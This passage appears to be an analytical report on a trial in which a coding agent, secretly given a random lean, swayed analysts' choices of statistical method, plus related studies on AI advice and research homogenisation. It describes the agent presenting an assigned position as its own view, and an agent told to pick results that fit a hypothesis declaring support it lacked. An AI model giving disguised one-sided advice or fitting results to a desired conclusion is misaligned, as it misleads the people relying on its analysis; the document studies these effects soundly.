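Reasonable trust should vary with the subject, however. Skill at statistics is a good reason to trust an adviser's choice of comparison method, but a much weaker reason to trust its view of what the cooperative should value, which the agent knew no more about than the analyst did. If analysts had trusted the agent only where it had shown competence, its lean should have influenced the comparison method most. Agreement was higher on outcome and weighting. This is only modest evidence against the idea, since the differences are small and analysts may have relied less on the agent for the comparison method because they knew the subject themselves.

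A more direct test would be whether people who trusted AI more also followed the agent more. IT之家 reports no reliable link, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the group was small and a link is hard to detect when nearly everyone follows the agent. Suppose the fifty analysts were evenly split between trusting and sceptical. Agreement rates of 90% and 82% would produce the overall figure of 86%, yet the two groups would differ by only about eight decisions out of 200.

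The study setting may also have contributed, because participants who are given an AI agent for a task may assume that the researchers want them to use its advice. Wright reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on human decisions. That guess could have made them more or less likely to follow the agent's advice, but six people are too few to explain a flip rate of 72 points. Many more could have been influenced by a vaguer sense that they were supposed to cooperate with the agent, and their guesses about the study's purpose would not reveal this.

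Persuasion, indifference, effort and trust probably all played a part, sometimes in the same analyst. Indifference and effort are the likelier explanations when an analyst typed nothing about a decision, but persuasion or trust must have mattered more when an analyst gave up a stated view. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary more than the side the agent took. If the agent named its preferred option without giving reasons, they could see how much its arguments added. If analysts thought aloud, as Iqbal's participants did, researchers could tell whether they were weighing a suggestion or just moving past it.

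### Was it manipulation?

凤凰网 quotes Alex Imas, a professor of behavioural science and economics at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, as writing that the experts copied almost all of the AI's advice while firmly believing they had judged independently. Imas reportedly called this classic subliminal manipulation.

凤凰网 quotes Imas in Chinese, and the word it uses, 潜意识, can mean "subconscious" as well as "subliminal". The English sentence that Wright quotes from a post by Imas praises the trial as "one of the most important pieces of social science" on how people and AI interact that Imas had seen in some time, and it contains no accusation. The charge of manipulation is worth considering on its merits, but the Chinese version may not match Imas's exact words.

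The translation "subliminal" is wrong for this trial, because a subliminal message is too brief or faint for people to perceive. The agent's advice appeared in writing on the screen, named the decision and gave reasons, and analysts could reread it, question it or turn it down. The other translation, "subconscious", would mean that analysts saw the advice but didn't realise how strongly it affected them. That may be true of many, though hardly of the analyst who typed out an acceptance of the agent's recommendation.

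Whether the agent manipulated anybody depends on what counts as manipulation. A commentary, *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*, reports a Google DeepMind paper's distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion. Rational persuasion respects people's autonomy by giving them facts, reasons and evidence that can survive scrutiny, while manipulation gets around scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or weakening a person's capacity to reason.

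By this standard, most of what the agent did was persuasion, because its arguments were honest and a competent statistician could check them. Herdagdelen and colleagues, quoted in KIberblick, attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". Barristers and sales staff routinely do the same, and few people would say that a barrister manipulates a judge.

The comparison also shows where the defence of the agent is weakest. A judge knows which side the barrister represents and hears from the other side before deciding. The analysts had no opposing advocate, and no reason to think the coding assistant was itself an advocate, because it presented its assigned position as its own view. Everything it said about the farms could survive scrutiny, but the analysts had no way to discover that its sincerity was false. They therefore didn't know to discount its arguments as they might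 a sales pitch.

The researchers were responsible for this concealment, which is common in psychological experiments. The trial could hardly have worked without it, since analysts who knew about the coin flip would have treated the agent's preferences differently. The charge of manipulation therefore applies more to the experiment than to ordinary work with an agent, where normally nobody assigns the agent a side at random. An agent can still give one-sided advice in ordinary work, and that advice is open to criticism even when it involves no deception.

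Telling the analysts about the coin flip just before they submitted their reports would have helped show whether the agent's arguments or its preference had swayed them. Analysts convinced by the arguments would have had little reason to change anything, because the case for measuring yield per hectare is equally good regardless of who makes it or why. Those who had relied on the agent's preference would have learned that it was worthless as evidence, and some would presumably have reconsidered their decision. The share who did so would be a fair estimate of how much of the 72 points depended on concealing the coin flip.

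## How the analysts explained their choices afterwards

After the analysts submitted their reports, Herdagdelen and colleagues gave them a questionnaire. According to 凤凰网, they had to write why they had chosen one option over the other for each decision, without looking back at their conversation with the agent. The researchers then compared the answers with the chat logs, looking for the agent's talking points, which were the arguments it had given during the task for the option it leaned towards. For example, if an agent had recommended yield per hectare because that measure doesn't change with the price of fuel, an analyst who later gave fuel prices as the reason for choosing it was repeating a talking point.

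The analysts also recalled which options they had chosen, rated how far the final recommendation was their own, and scored their confidence in it.

### How many people answered

Fifty analysts worked with the agent, but the published percentages probably cover only 48 of them. In a group of fifty, each person counts for 2%, so every share would be an even number, but two of the main results are 77% and 15%. Of the group sizes from 41 to 50, only 48 can produce the four shares in the table below. Two missing answers are too few to change any of the results much.

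| Result | Reported share | Implied number out of 48 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated at least one talking point | 77% | 37 | 63–87% |
| Mentioned the agent in any answer | 15% | 7 | 7–27% |
| Rated the recommendation more their own than the agent's | 52% | 25 | 38–66% |
| Rated it mostly or entirely their own | 35% | 17 | 23–50% |

Press reports disagree about the last row. 凤凰网 counts the 35% as part of the 52%, which must be right, because anybody who thinks a recommendation is mostly their own also thinks it is more their own than the agent's. IT之家 presents the 35% as a separate group from the 52%, which would mean that 87% of analysts claimed the recommendation as theirs. But Herdagdelen and colleagues write of "more than half", which would be an odd way to describe 87%.

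Seventeen analysts said the recommendation was mostly or entirely their own, and another eight said it was slightly more theirs than the agent's. The other 23 presumably gave the agent at least equal credit. Those 25 are "more than half" of the 48 analysts by one person. 凤凰网 writes that this 52% firmly believed the conclusion came from their own judgement, but "firmly" describes at most the 17.

Even those 17 may have been roughly right, because an analyst who compared the estimate with the board's threshold and drew the conclusion had done that part of the work. The rating is a poor guide to how analysts saw the choices of method, where the agent had much more influence.

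### Repeating an argument

Of the 48 analysts, 37 (77%) reused at least one of the agent's arguments, but that share is a poor measure of how much of their reasoning came from the agent. Each analyst gave four answers on method, for a total of 192. The share would be 77% if each of the 37 repeated a single argument in one answer, which is about a fifth of all the answers, or if they repeated the agent in every answer they wrote.

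The 15% figure counts the seven analysts who mentioned the agent in at least one answer. Even if all seven mentioned it in all four of their answers, that would make 28 answers, fewer than the number that repeated its arguments. At least 30 of the 48 analysts used one of its arguments and never mentioned it.

Analysts who repeated an agent's argument may not have got it from the agent. The main argument for difference-in-differences is in any textbook on the method, and a trained analyst would probably give it with or without an agent. The researchers could estimate how often this happens by looking at the analysts who went against their agent's lean. Those analysts had to justify one option when their own agent had argued for the other. If their reasons still matched what other analysts' agents had said for the option they chose, the match would be due to coincidence or common knowledge.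 There were only about 28 such decisions, so the estimate would be rough.

Close copying is harder to explain that way. 凤凰网 reports that many analysts reproduced the agent's arguments word for word, but the wording in the paper's abstract is "sometimes nearly verbatim", a weaker claim about both how often they copied and how closely. The analysts wrote their answers without the chat in front of them, so near-verbatim answers suggest that they remembered the agent's wording. But they had just finished a report, and may have remembered the wording from that.

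### Memory and confidence

The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. On 39% of decisions, they had typed neither a view nor a question about alternatives, so they may not have noticed some of those decisions at all. An analyst who didn't know that the agent had weighted all farms equally, for example, could only have guessed at the weighting afterwards. Guessing between two options gives the right answer half the time, so the analysts' accuracy would have to be well above half to show that they generally knew what their analysis had done.

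凤凰网 labels the questionnaire results 记忆篡改, "tampering with memory". The analysts' accurate recall of their choices is evidence against that label. An analyst can remember choosing yield per hectare and still be wrong about who first brought up fuel prices, but the researchers cannot tell from comparing answers with logs what the analysts believed about that.

Analysts rated their confidence from 0, about as good as a coin flip, to 100, meaning they would stake their professional reputation on the conclusion. 凤凰网 reports an average of 71 among analysts who followed the agent on all four choices of method and 73 among those who went against it at least once. With groups this small, the true gap could easily be ten points wider. Still, the analysts who always followed the agent did not feel they were merely guessing, and a manager could not have identified them by asking how sure they were.

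The confidence scores of 73 and 71 are both high, given that a competent colleague with the same data could have chosen other methods and reached the opposite recommendation. That was a reason for doubt whichever side an analyst had taken. In *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, Requarth (2026) quotes Daniel Kahneman's remark that confidence depends on how coherent a story is, and much less on the quality or amount of the information behind it. This may explain the high scores, because the agent gave a good reason for each choice and rarely brought up the other side, which made its story very coherent.

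### Why so few mentioned the agent

Herdagdelen and colleagues write that the analysts' accounts "often did not reflect" how much the agent had settled. This wording does not explain why, and there are at least four possible reasons. The easiest way to tell them apart would be to ask analysts where a particular argument in their answer came from.

| Explanation for the silence | Likely answer about where the argument came from | What else one would expect |
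|---|---|---|
| The question was about reasons, not sources | "The agent" | More mentions if the question were "How did you arrive at this?" |
| The analyst had adopted the argument | "The agent, but I agree with it" | The analyst uses the argument again on a later project, without the agent |
| The analyst had forgotten the source | "Me", or "I'm not sure" | More mistakes as time passes |
| The analyst preferred not to say | "Me" | More mentions in anonymous answers |

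Nobody asked the analysts that, but two of their other answers can be combined. Twenty-three people did not rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only seven mentioned the agent in writing. Even if all seven were among the 23, and assuming the same 48 people answered both parts, at least 16 analysts, a third of the group, gave the agent at least equal credit on the rating scale but never mentioned it in their written answers. They had not forgotten the agent's contribution and weren't hiding it from the researchers, because they had just reported it on the scale. The simplest explanation is that they took "why this option?" as a request for a reason and gave one.

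This leaves the question open for the other analysts, and it doesn't completely rule out forgetting among the 16. Those 16 could remember that the agent had helped a great deal and still be mistaken about a particular argument.

The copying is also evidence against deliberate concealment. Someone who wanted to pass off an argument as their own would probably reword it, especially when writing for researchers who likely had a record of the conversation.

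It is hard to say whether 15% is low without knowing how often people credit any adviser when they explain a choice, and the trial had no human advisers for comparison. Someone asked why they picked a restaurant, for example, usually talks about the food and only sometimes mentions the friend who recommended it. If analysts who had taken the same advice from a human colleague also mentioned the colleague 15% of the time, the result would show nothing particular to AI, but if they mentioned the colleague 60% of the time, it would be a serious finding.

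Turner concludes from the 15% figure that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That may well be true, but the written answers don't test it, because the analysts were explaining their choices, not estimating their reliance. The ownership rating comes closer to a test, and the group split almost evenly on it. A form that asked directly whether AI had affected a given choice might produce a figure well above 15%, though some of the answers could be wrong.

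### Reasons and causes

People are often wrong about what affected their choices. The standard reference is Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of the experiments it describes, shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, the shoppers talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters suggested that position might have mattered, almost everybody denied it.

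Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to what causes their choices. When asked why they chose a pair of stockings, people answer from a general idea of what makes a stocking good, much as an onlooker would. Their answer can be a sensible reason for liking a stocking and still have nothing to do with why they picked that pair.

Two analysts could give equally sound reasons for choosing opposite measures, even when only the coin flip explained why they differed. No analyst knew about the coin flip, so they could at most have reported that the agent had argued for the option they chose.

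But the comparison with the stockings is imperfect, because being on the right is no reason to prefer a stocking, whereas insulation from fuel prices is a reason to prefer a measure. If that argument persuaded an analyst who later repeats it, the analyst is reporting the cause of the choice correctly and leaving out only where the argument came from. The stockings are a better comparison for whatever part of the agent's influence came from speaking first or from the analyst's general trust in it. Few people would justify a statistical method by writing "because the agent said so before I had thought about it", and many wouldn't know that this was the reason.

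The estate agents who denied that listing prices had swayed them, in a 1987 experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, were like the shoppers, who also denied an influence that somebody had suggested to them. The analysts were more like the students in that experiment, who admitted that the price had affected them. When the analysts rated the recommendation, nearly half gave the AI agent at least equal credit. One likely reason for the difference is that estate agents are supposed to be able to value a house whatever the seller is asking, so admitting the influence means admitting a professional failing. Analysts can admit to taking sensible advice on statistics without implying that they are bad at their job.

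People can also come up with reasons after making a choice. Johansson, Hall, Sikström and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some rounds the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most of the time they showed what psychologists call choice blindness: they did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had never made, occasionally by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had.

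The analysts mostly remembered their choices correctly, and nobody had swapped them. But on many decisions an analyst had typed nothing and the agent had gone ahead with its own preference. When that analyst had to give a reason on the questionnaire, the easiest one to give was the argument the agent had made an hour earlier. In that case the argument became the analyst's reason only when somebody asked for one, and had not persuaded the analyst to choose yield per hectare. The 77% is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks, because it includes both analysts whom an argument convinced and analysts who used it afterwards to explain their choice.

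Asking analysts for their reasons when they make a decision, and again at the end, would help separate the reasons they had at the time from those they formed later. An analyst who had no reason at first but a fluent one an hour later probably picked it up in between.

Requarth describes a recent experiment on whether people notice AI influence. Participants wrote essays on contentious subjects such as the death penalty while an autocomplete tool offered suggestions that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and most of them did not notice. Most described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", but they may have found them reasonable because their own opinions had already shifted. Calling the suggestions balanced shows that these participants did not see the slant, which is slightly different from not knowing that the suggestions had affected them.

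Requarth argues that experts miss such effects because spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that their view of the whole problem has shifted. This explanation fits the trial well. An analyst who asked whether yield per hectare was a reasonable measure would have correctly answered yes, without noticing that yield per unit of cost had never come up.

Knowing more about AI may not help either. In another study that Requarth cites, people used ChatGPT on questions from the American law school admission test. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. The study compared people's estimates with their actual scores, which is impossible for the choices in Anthropic's trial. It compared different people and did not train anyone, so it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse at judging their own performance.

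### Remembering whose idea it was

Psychologists use the term "source memory" for memory of where information came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argued that people work out who said something from what the memory is like, and seldom store the source as a label. People tend to remember a voice or a place when they recall somebody else's remark, and some of the effort of thinking when they recall an idea of their own.

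When analysts remember an argument from a coding agent, they have few cues that it came from somebody else. It arrives as text, without a voice or a face, in the same window where the analyst is typing. If the analyst then works on it, perhaps by adapting it to the Greenfields data or rewriting it for the report, the memory also includes the analyst's own effort. In *Elaboration Inflation*, Stark and Perfect (2006) found that people who had thought of ways to improve another person's idea were more likely to claim it later as their own.

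These errors do happen, but usually not very often. In Brown and Murphy's *Cryptomnesia* (1989), groups of people took turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments, and later tried to list only their own answers. Other people's answers made up less than a tenth of what they listed. If the analysts' memories failed at a similar rate, forgetting would explain only a minority of the missing acknowledgements. The analysts answered straight after a session of about an hour, when memory for a conversation should be fairly good.

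Working with AI may make it harder for people to remember which ideas and words were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas and write them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants tried to say which ideas and texts had involved the AI. They were less accurate when they had used it, especially when the AI had supplied only the idea or only the text, so that they had to remember a different source for each.

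Most of the analysts' work was mixed in this way. The analyst from Tamkin's story, who spent 40 minutes on a plan and then accepted two changes, would have a report that combined a plan largely their own with two choices that were not. They could probably tell these apart an hour later but perhaps not a week later, and in ordinary work people often have to defend an analysis weeks or months after they finish it. So forgetting probably explains little of the silence in the trial, but it could matter more in a real cooperative, where the board might ask about the weighting at its next quarterly meeting.

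### Would the analysts have hidden it?

There is plenty of evidence that people keep quiet about using AI at work. Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists and 125 worked in creative jobs. In the general group, 69% mentioned the social stigma that can come with using AI. One fact-checker said nothing when a colleague said they hated AI, and told no one how they worked because of how a lot of people feel about it. Among the creatives, 70% mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought of their AI use. One, a map artist, did not want the stigma attached to the business's image.

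The 69% includes everyone who mentioned stigma, even those who did so because a colleague suffers from it or to say that they don't care, so it is not the share who conceal their use. An AI tool produced the figure by sorting the transcripts into themes. The Irish Times' *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026) raises the possibility that people answer differently when a chatbot asks the questions. They could be franker because no human is there to judge them, or more polite about AI than they would be with a human interviewer.

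Gillespie, Lockey, Ward and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence when they asked directly about concealment. In their survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, more than half of the employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own work.

Some people have a more practical motive than embarrassment for hiding their use of AI. *Peer review in the age of machines* cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, over half of whom had used AI tools when reviewing manuscripts. Such use often breaks publishers' rules against uploading unpublished work, which gives reviewers good reason not to tell the editor.

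Neither motive applies easily to the trial. The researchers supplied the agent and expected the analysts to use it, so the analysts broke no rule by using it and could not have hoped to hide that they had. The stigma that the fact-checker described comes from colleagues who dislike AI, and such colleagues are probably rare at a company that sells it.

More plausibly, an analyst might happily admit to using the agent for the code but be embarrassed to admit that it had also chosen the outcome measure, since that was supposed to be the expert's job. The creatives in Anthropic's interviews drew a similar line. All 125 wanted to stay in control of their work, but many acknowledged that AI had sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas. A musician said "I hate to admit it" before explaining that the plugin had most of the control. They were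 uncomfortable saying this, but they did say it once the conversation was about AI.

Some people may sincerely describe their own part as larger than it was. In the same interviews, 65% of participants said that AI mainly worked with them rather than doing tasks for them. When Anthropic classified actual conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks looked like collaboration and 49% looked like delegation. The gap is at best suggestive, because the first figure is a share of people, the second is a share of tasks, and the two groups of users were different. Anthropic also points out that people may rework what Claude gives them after the chat ends, which would make their use more collaborative than it appears in the logs.

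Leaving out a helper is also an old habit that has little to do with AI. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner, Lehmann and colleagues (2024) asked people to write short personal texts with a language model's help. Participants did not see themselves as the owners of text the model had written, yet they tended not to name the model as an author. The 16 analysts who credited the agent on the scale but left it out of their prose did something similar. The gap between perceived ownership and named authorship was even wider when participants believed a human ghostwriter had written the text, which stigma against AI cannot explain.

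Analysts have the same habit at work. In a report to a board, they justify choosing yield per hectare by its merits and hardly ever add that a colleague suggested it. The participants had spent an hour playing the lead analyst of Greenfields, so many may have answered the questionnaire as though the board would read it. Herdagdelen and colleagues could check this by telling half the participants that their explanations were for the board and the other half that only the researchers would see them. If the second group mentioned the agent much more often, the 15% would mostly reflect how analysts think a justification should be written.

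## Analysts without AI and agents without an assigned lean

Eleven of the 61 analysts whom Herdagdelen and colleagues recruited chose to do the Greenfields task without the agent. They took longer and more often made serious mistakes than those who used it. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that reviewers assessed all 61 analyses without knowing who had used Claude Code, and counted those with a flaw in method or code serious enough to invalidate the result.

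| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 11 | 50 |
| Analyses with a serious flaw | 6 (55%) | 3 (6%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 28–79% | 2–16% |
| Median time | 90 minutes | 65 minutes |

Reviewers can find a flaw of this kind, such as subtracting the wrong year's harvest, but not the agent's influence on the choices of method. So the agent may have improved the part of the work that reviewers can check while taking over much of the rest.

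If the agent made no difference and people had been assigned at random to groups of these sizes, a gap in errors this large would occur about once in 1,800 trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the analysts chose whether to use the agent. Those who turned down a coding agent in 2026 may have been weaker programmers who had never got used to one and would have made more mistakes anyway. They may equally have been confident veterans, in which case the comparison understates how much the agent helped. The times are even harder to interpret, because the median for eleven people is just the sixth-fastest time, and careful analysts may also be slow. The blinding may have been imperfect too, because an agent's code is often easy to recognise.

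But self-selection would have to be strong to explain the whole difference. Nine analysts made a serious error, and six of them were in a group that made up only 18% of the total. All 61 had passed the same screening, which should have removed the least competent. The difference is probably due partly to the agent preventing some errors and partly to self-selection.

Even if the agent caused only half of the 49-point gap, an employer who banned it to protect independent judgement would get about one extra invalid analysis in every four. An invalid estimate can mislead a board at least as badly as a debatable choice of weighting.

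The trial didn't include an agent that writes and checks the code but offers no opinion on the four choices of method. Such an agent may be able to reduce errors without influencing analysts much, because the fall in errors presumably came from the coding and checking, while the influence came from the advice. 凤凰网 leaves out this option when it concludes that there is no going back and presents the choice as one between frequent blunders and a mind that AI has secretly taken over.

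### What the agent chose when nobody assigned it a side

The coin flips show that an agent can sway analysts' judgements, but not which way an ordinary agent would sway them. Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore also ran the agent without an assigned lean. According to KIberblick, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

Read literally, this means that 91 in 100 runs gave the same answers on all five decisions. An agent with no preferences would produce any particular one of the 32 possible sets of answers about 3% of the time. The figure could instead be an average across decisions, meaning that on a typical decision the agent took its usual option in 91% of runs. The full set of usual answers would then have appeared in between 55% and 91% of runs, and in about 62% if departures from the usual options were independent. The agent has firm preferences on either reading, but they are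 firmer on the literal one, where it chose its usual option about 98% of the time on each decision.

The fifth option adds less to this than the other four because the recommendation mostly follows from the estimate, and the same methods give nearly the same estimate every time.

KIberblick cites the check in response to an obvious objection to the trial, that the researchers had told the agent to take sides. The check only partly answers that objection. An ordinary agent evidently does have a preference on these decisions, but the 72-point flip rate measures the effect of an agent that raised its preference at every decision and made the best case for it. An uninstructed agent might mention the alternatives, which would weaken its influence, or might write the code its usual way without comment, which could strengthen it.

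Measuring the influence of an ordinary agent would require randomly assigning some analysts to use one and others to work alone, then comparing their choices. The eleven analysts who worked alone can't serve as the comparison group because they chose to work alone and are too few to show what analysts prefer unprompted.

### Why random leans cancel and a shared default doesn't

An agent's default is the option it takes when nobody tells it otherwise. A shared default could influence each analyst as strongly as the trial's random leans and still affect the whole profession very differently.

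Without AI, 100 hypothetical analysts would split evenly between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. With agents, as in the trial, the agent's lean determines the choice for 72 of them, and the other 28 keep to their own preference. If a coin flip sets each agent's lean, the 72 split 36 to 36 and the 28 split 14 to 14. The total is 50 to 50, the same as without agents, even though 72 of the analysts would have chosen differently had their coin landed the other way. If all the agents default to yield per hectare, all 72 choose it and so do 14 of the others, which makes the total 86 to 14.

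A default can also turn a minority view into the majority one. If 30 analysts in 100 would choose an option unaided, a shared default would raise that to about 80, the 72 who follow the agent plus about eight of the other 28. If 90 in 100 would choose it unaided, the default would raise that to about 97, a small change. These figures hold only if an ordinary default is as persuasive as an assigned lean, which nobody has tested.

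The difference matters most to anyone who commissions several analyses in the hope that individual quirks will average out. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth when its members' opinions are correlated:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of analysts and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between any two of them. In the evenly split example, each analyst's choice correlates at 0.72 with the agent's default. Two analysts who never speak to each other are connected only through that default, so the correlation between them is 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52. Ten analysts are then equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to only about 1.9.

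When leans are random, *ρ* is zero and ten analysts count as ten independent ones. The coding mistakes of people who work without an agent are probably closer to this case, since one person miscodes a variable and another picks the wrong year. These mistakes harm a single analysis more than a debatable default does, but they are less likely to bias a whole field in the same direction.

### Agreement that looks independent

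Herdagdelen and colleagues warn, IT之家 reports, that if many teams used the same model, its default preferences could produce a "false consensus". Where the evidence allows several defensible analyses, different teams would normally choose different ones, but teams that all work with one agent and mostly accept its preferences will tend to choose the same one. Outsiders will see separate teams at separate institutions reaching the same answer and giving sound reasons for it, and will take this as confirmation. The teams may make the same mistake, since each has seen only its own conversation with the agent.

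Suppose the Greenfields board asks ten consultants to analyse its data separately. As in the earlier invented example, the starting estimate is 3.5%, and each of the four choices of method moves it up or down by one point. Suppose also that the agent's default raises the estimate on all four choices, and that the consultants follow it on 86% of decisions. The table compares them with ten consultants who choose independently and have no overall preference.

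| Estimated gain | Independent choices | One shared default |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% or more | 3 consultants | 9 consultants |
| 3.5% | 4 consultants | 1 consultant |
| 1.5% or less | 3 consultants | None |

The independent consultants would leave the board with an obvious disagreement, which is uncomfortable but accurate because the answer depends on what the board means by productivity. The other ten, using the same data, would give it nine estimates well above its threshold of 3–4%. The board would probably roll out the programme and believe it had been unusually careful.

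The invented default is extreme because all four of its options move the estimate in the same direction. If two raised it and two lowered it, about six of the ten consultants would arrive at exactly 3.5%. The board would then be too confident that the programme was borderline.

Herdagdelen and colleagues are especially concerned about AI safety research, where IT之家 reports that they see a threat to independent review. For instance, two outside groups testing whether a company's new model cheats might have to decide whether an abandoned attempt counts as cheating. If both groups analyse their results with that company's own agent, its default could decide the answer for both, even if nobody at the company intended it. This is an extrapolation from a trial about farms, and safety researchers may have firmer views on cheating than the analysts had on crop yields.

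How much this matters depends on how many teams use the same tool. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week, but 86% of those used Claude Code (the trial's headline figure is also 86%, by coincidence). OpenAI's Codex was next, at 31%, so some people used both. The chance that two randomly picked respondents both used Claude Code would be about 3%, or about 74% if both were agent users.

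Social science was protected from a shared default in early 2026 because most researchers had not adopted agents, not because the adopters used different ones. Adoption was already much higher in economics, at 39%, and has probably risen since. It was also higher among doctoral students and postdocs than among tenured professors, and junior researchers are more likely to work directly with the code and data. The survey probably overstates Claude Code's share, because Anthropic recruited the respondents for a study that offered them access to Claude.

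### When many teams analyse the same data

Research on human analysts suggests how much disagreement a shared default could hide. Silberzahn, Uhlmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences.

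Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) ran the larger project, on immigration and support for social policy. Their 73 teams worked from the same data, but their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The share of a team's statistical tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

The spread between teams was the useful finding, because someone who read only one of those analyses would not have known how much the result depended on the choice of method. If all 29 teams analysing the football data had used the same agent and accepted its defaults, their results would probably have varied less and made readers more confident, without providing better evidence about referees.

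Uniformity would have some benefits, however. In the immigration project, researchers' political views had influenced their methods. A common default would at least stop each team from choosing the method that suited its politics, and it would make results easier to compare. But it would also replace many small biases, which partly offset each other, with a single one that nobody chose.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (also listed as *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents narrow the range of methods. They gave the immigration question to Claude Code and Codex, ran each agent 20 times from a fresh start, and compared the results with those of 20 teams drawn at random from the 73 human teams. In each run, the agent planned the analysis, wrote the code and drew a conclusion without human intervention.

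The agents used a variety of methods. Claude Code tried about 53 specifications per run, Codex about 18, and the human teams about 16. A specification is one complete plan for an analysis, with its own outcome, sample and statistical technique. Alizadeh and colleagues coded 174 methodological decisions for every specification, and none of the agents' specifications matched a human one on all 174.

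They also measured how much pairs of specifications overlapped, by dividing the number of decisions found in both by the number found in either. The overlap for a typical pair was about 45% for the human teams, about the same for Claude Code, and 70% for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues write that Codex matched the diversity of the human teams, which is fair if diversity means the number of specifications, but Codex was clearly more uniform by the overlap measure.

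### Whether varied methods contradict fixed defaults

One study found that an agent varied its methods as much as 20 human teams did, while another found that an agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies counted different things.

Alizadeh and colleagues counted everything the agents tried. Much of Claude Code's variety came from robustness checks, which vary the method deliberately to see whether a result holds. An analyst in the Greenfields task had to submit a single best estimate, so only the agent's preferred specification mattered, not the dozens of others it might have run. The agents also had fixed habits in choosing their main specifications in the immigration runs. Claude Code's included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving, while Codex's used one or the other. None of the 342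 human specifications used both as main measures. A hundred teams that relied on Claude Code could try thousands of variants between them and still share a main method that none of the human teams in the comparison had used.

An agent with strong preferences can also produce specifications that look varied when there are many decisions to make. Suppose an agent took its favourite option 98% of the time on each of 174 unrelated decisions. Two of its specifications would match on every decision only about once in a thousand comparisons. A reader who saw that almost no two were identical could easily conclude that the agent had no defaults.

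Some of the variation was real, though. Claude Code used one set of 13 countries in only half of its runs, so it had no fixed preference to pass on for that decision. The 91% figure describes five decisions in one task with Claude Opus 4.8, while the immigration runs used its predecessor, Opus 4.7. An agent may not be equally consistent on every judgement call. Its consistency on a given problem can be checked fairly cheaply by running it many times and recording its main specification each time.

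The agents varied less than the human teams in which countries they included, the decision most like the Greenfields choice of farms. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only two of the 20 Claude Code runs and one of the 20 Codex runs did. Using agents from different companies might not restore the missing variety, because a typical Claude Code specification had more in common with a Codex one (55% overlap) than with a human one (38%).

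None of this had much effect on the answer. Two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy, a similar proportion to the human teams (eight of 72). One reason is that most specifications, whether from humans or agents, found no clear effect, so a different default would usually have led to the same conclusion. The Greenfields data, by contrast, were designed so that each choice moved the estimate. The agents could also search the web, where the published immigration studies are easy to find, so their agreement with the human teams may not have been entirely independent.

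Alizadeh and colleagues made Claude Code's conclusions largely uniform and wrong by telling the agents to try various defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although its estimates hardly changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%.

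The change came mostly from how the agent turned numbers into a verdict. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans set out in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six results had to be significant. Under the new instructions only eight did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without such a rule ended in support. Here the user influenced the agent and the estimates hardly changed, whereas in the Greenfields trial the agent influenced the analyst, mainly through the methods. The new instructions had much less effect on Codex, whose verdicts in favour rose from three to five, a difference that chance could easily explain.

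## Other experiments on how people take advice from AI

The analysts' readiness to follow the agent is surprising because older research on advice mostly finds that people listen too little. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, hears another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. Most people move towards the advice, but not far enough to make their answers as accurate as they could be.

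### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists measure this movement as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a visitor to a farm guesses that a field will yield 5 tonnes of wheat per hectare. An adviser says 8, and the visitor settles on 6. The visitor has moved 1 tonne of a possible 3, giving the advice a weight of 33%. Ignoring the advice would be 0% and adopting it would be 100%. Averages of 30–40% are typical. If the visitor and the adviser are equally good judges, 50% would usually be better, because averaging two guesses tends to cancel some of the error in each.

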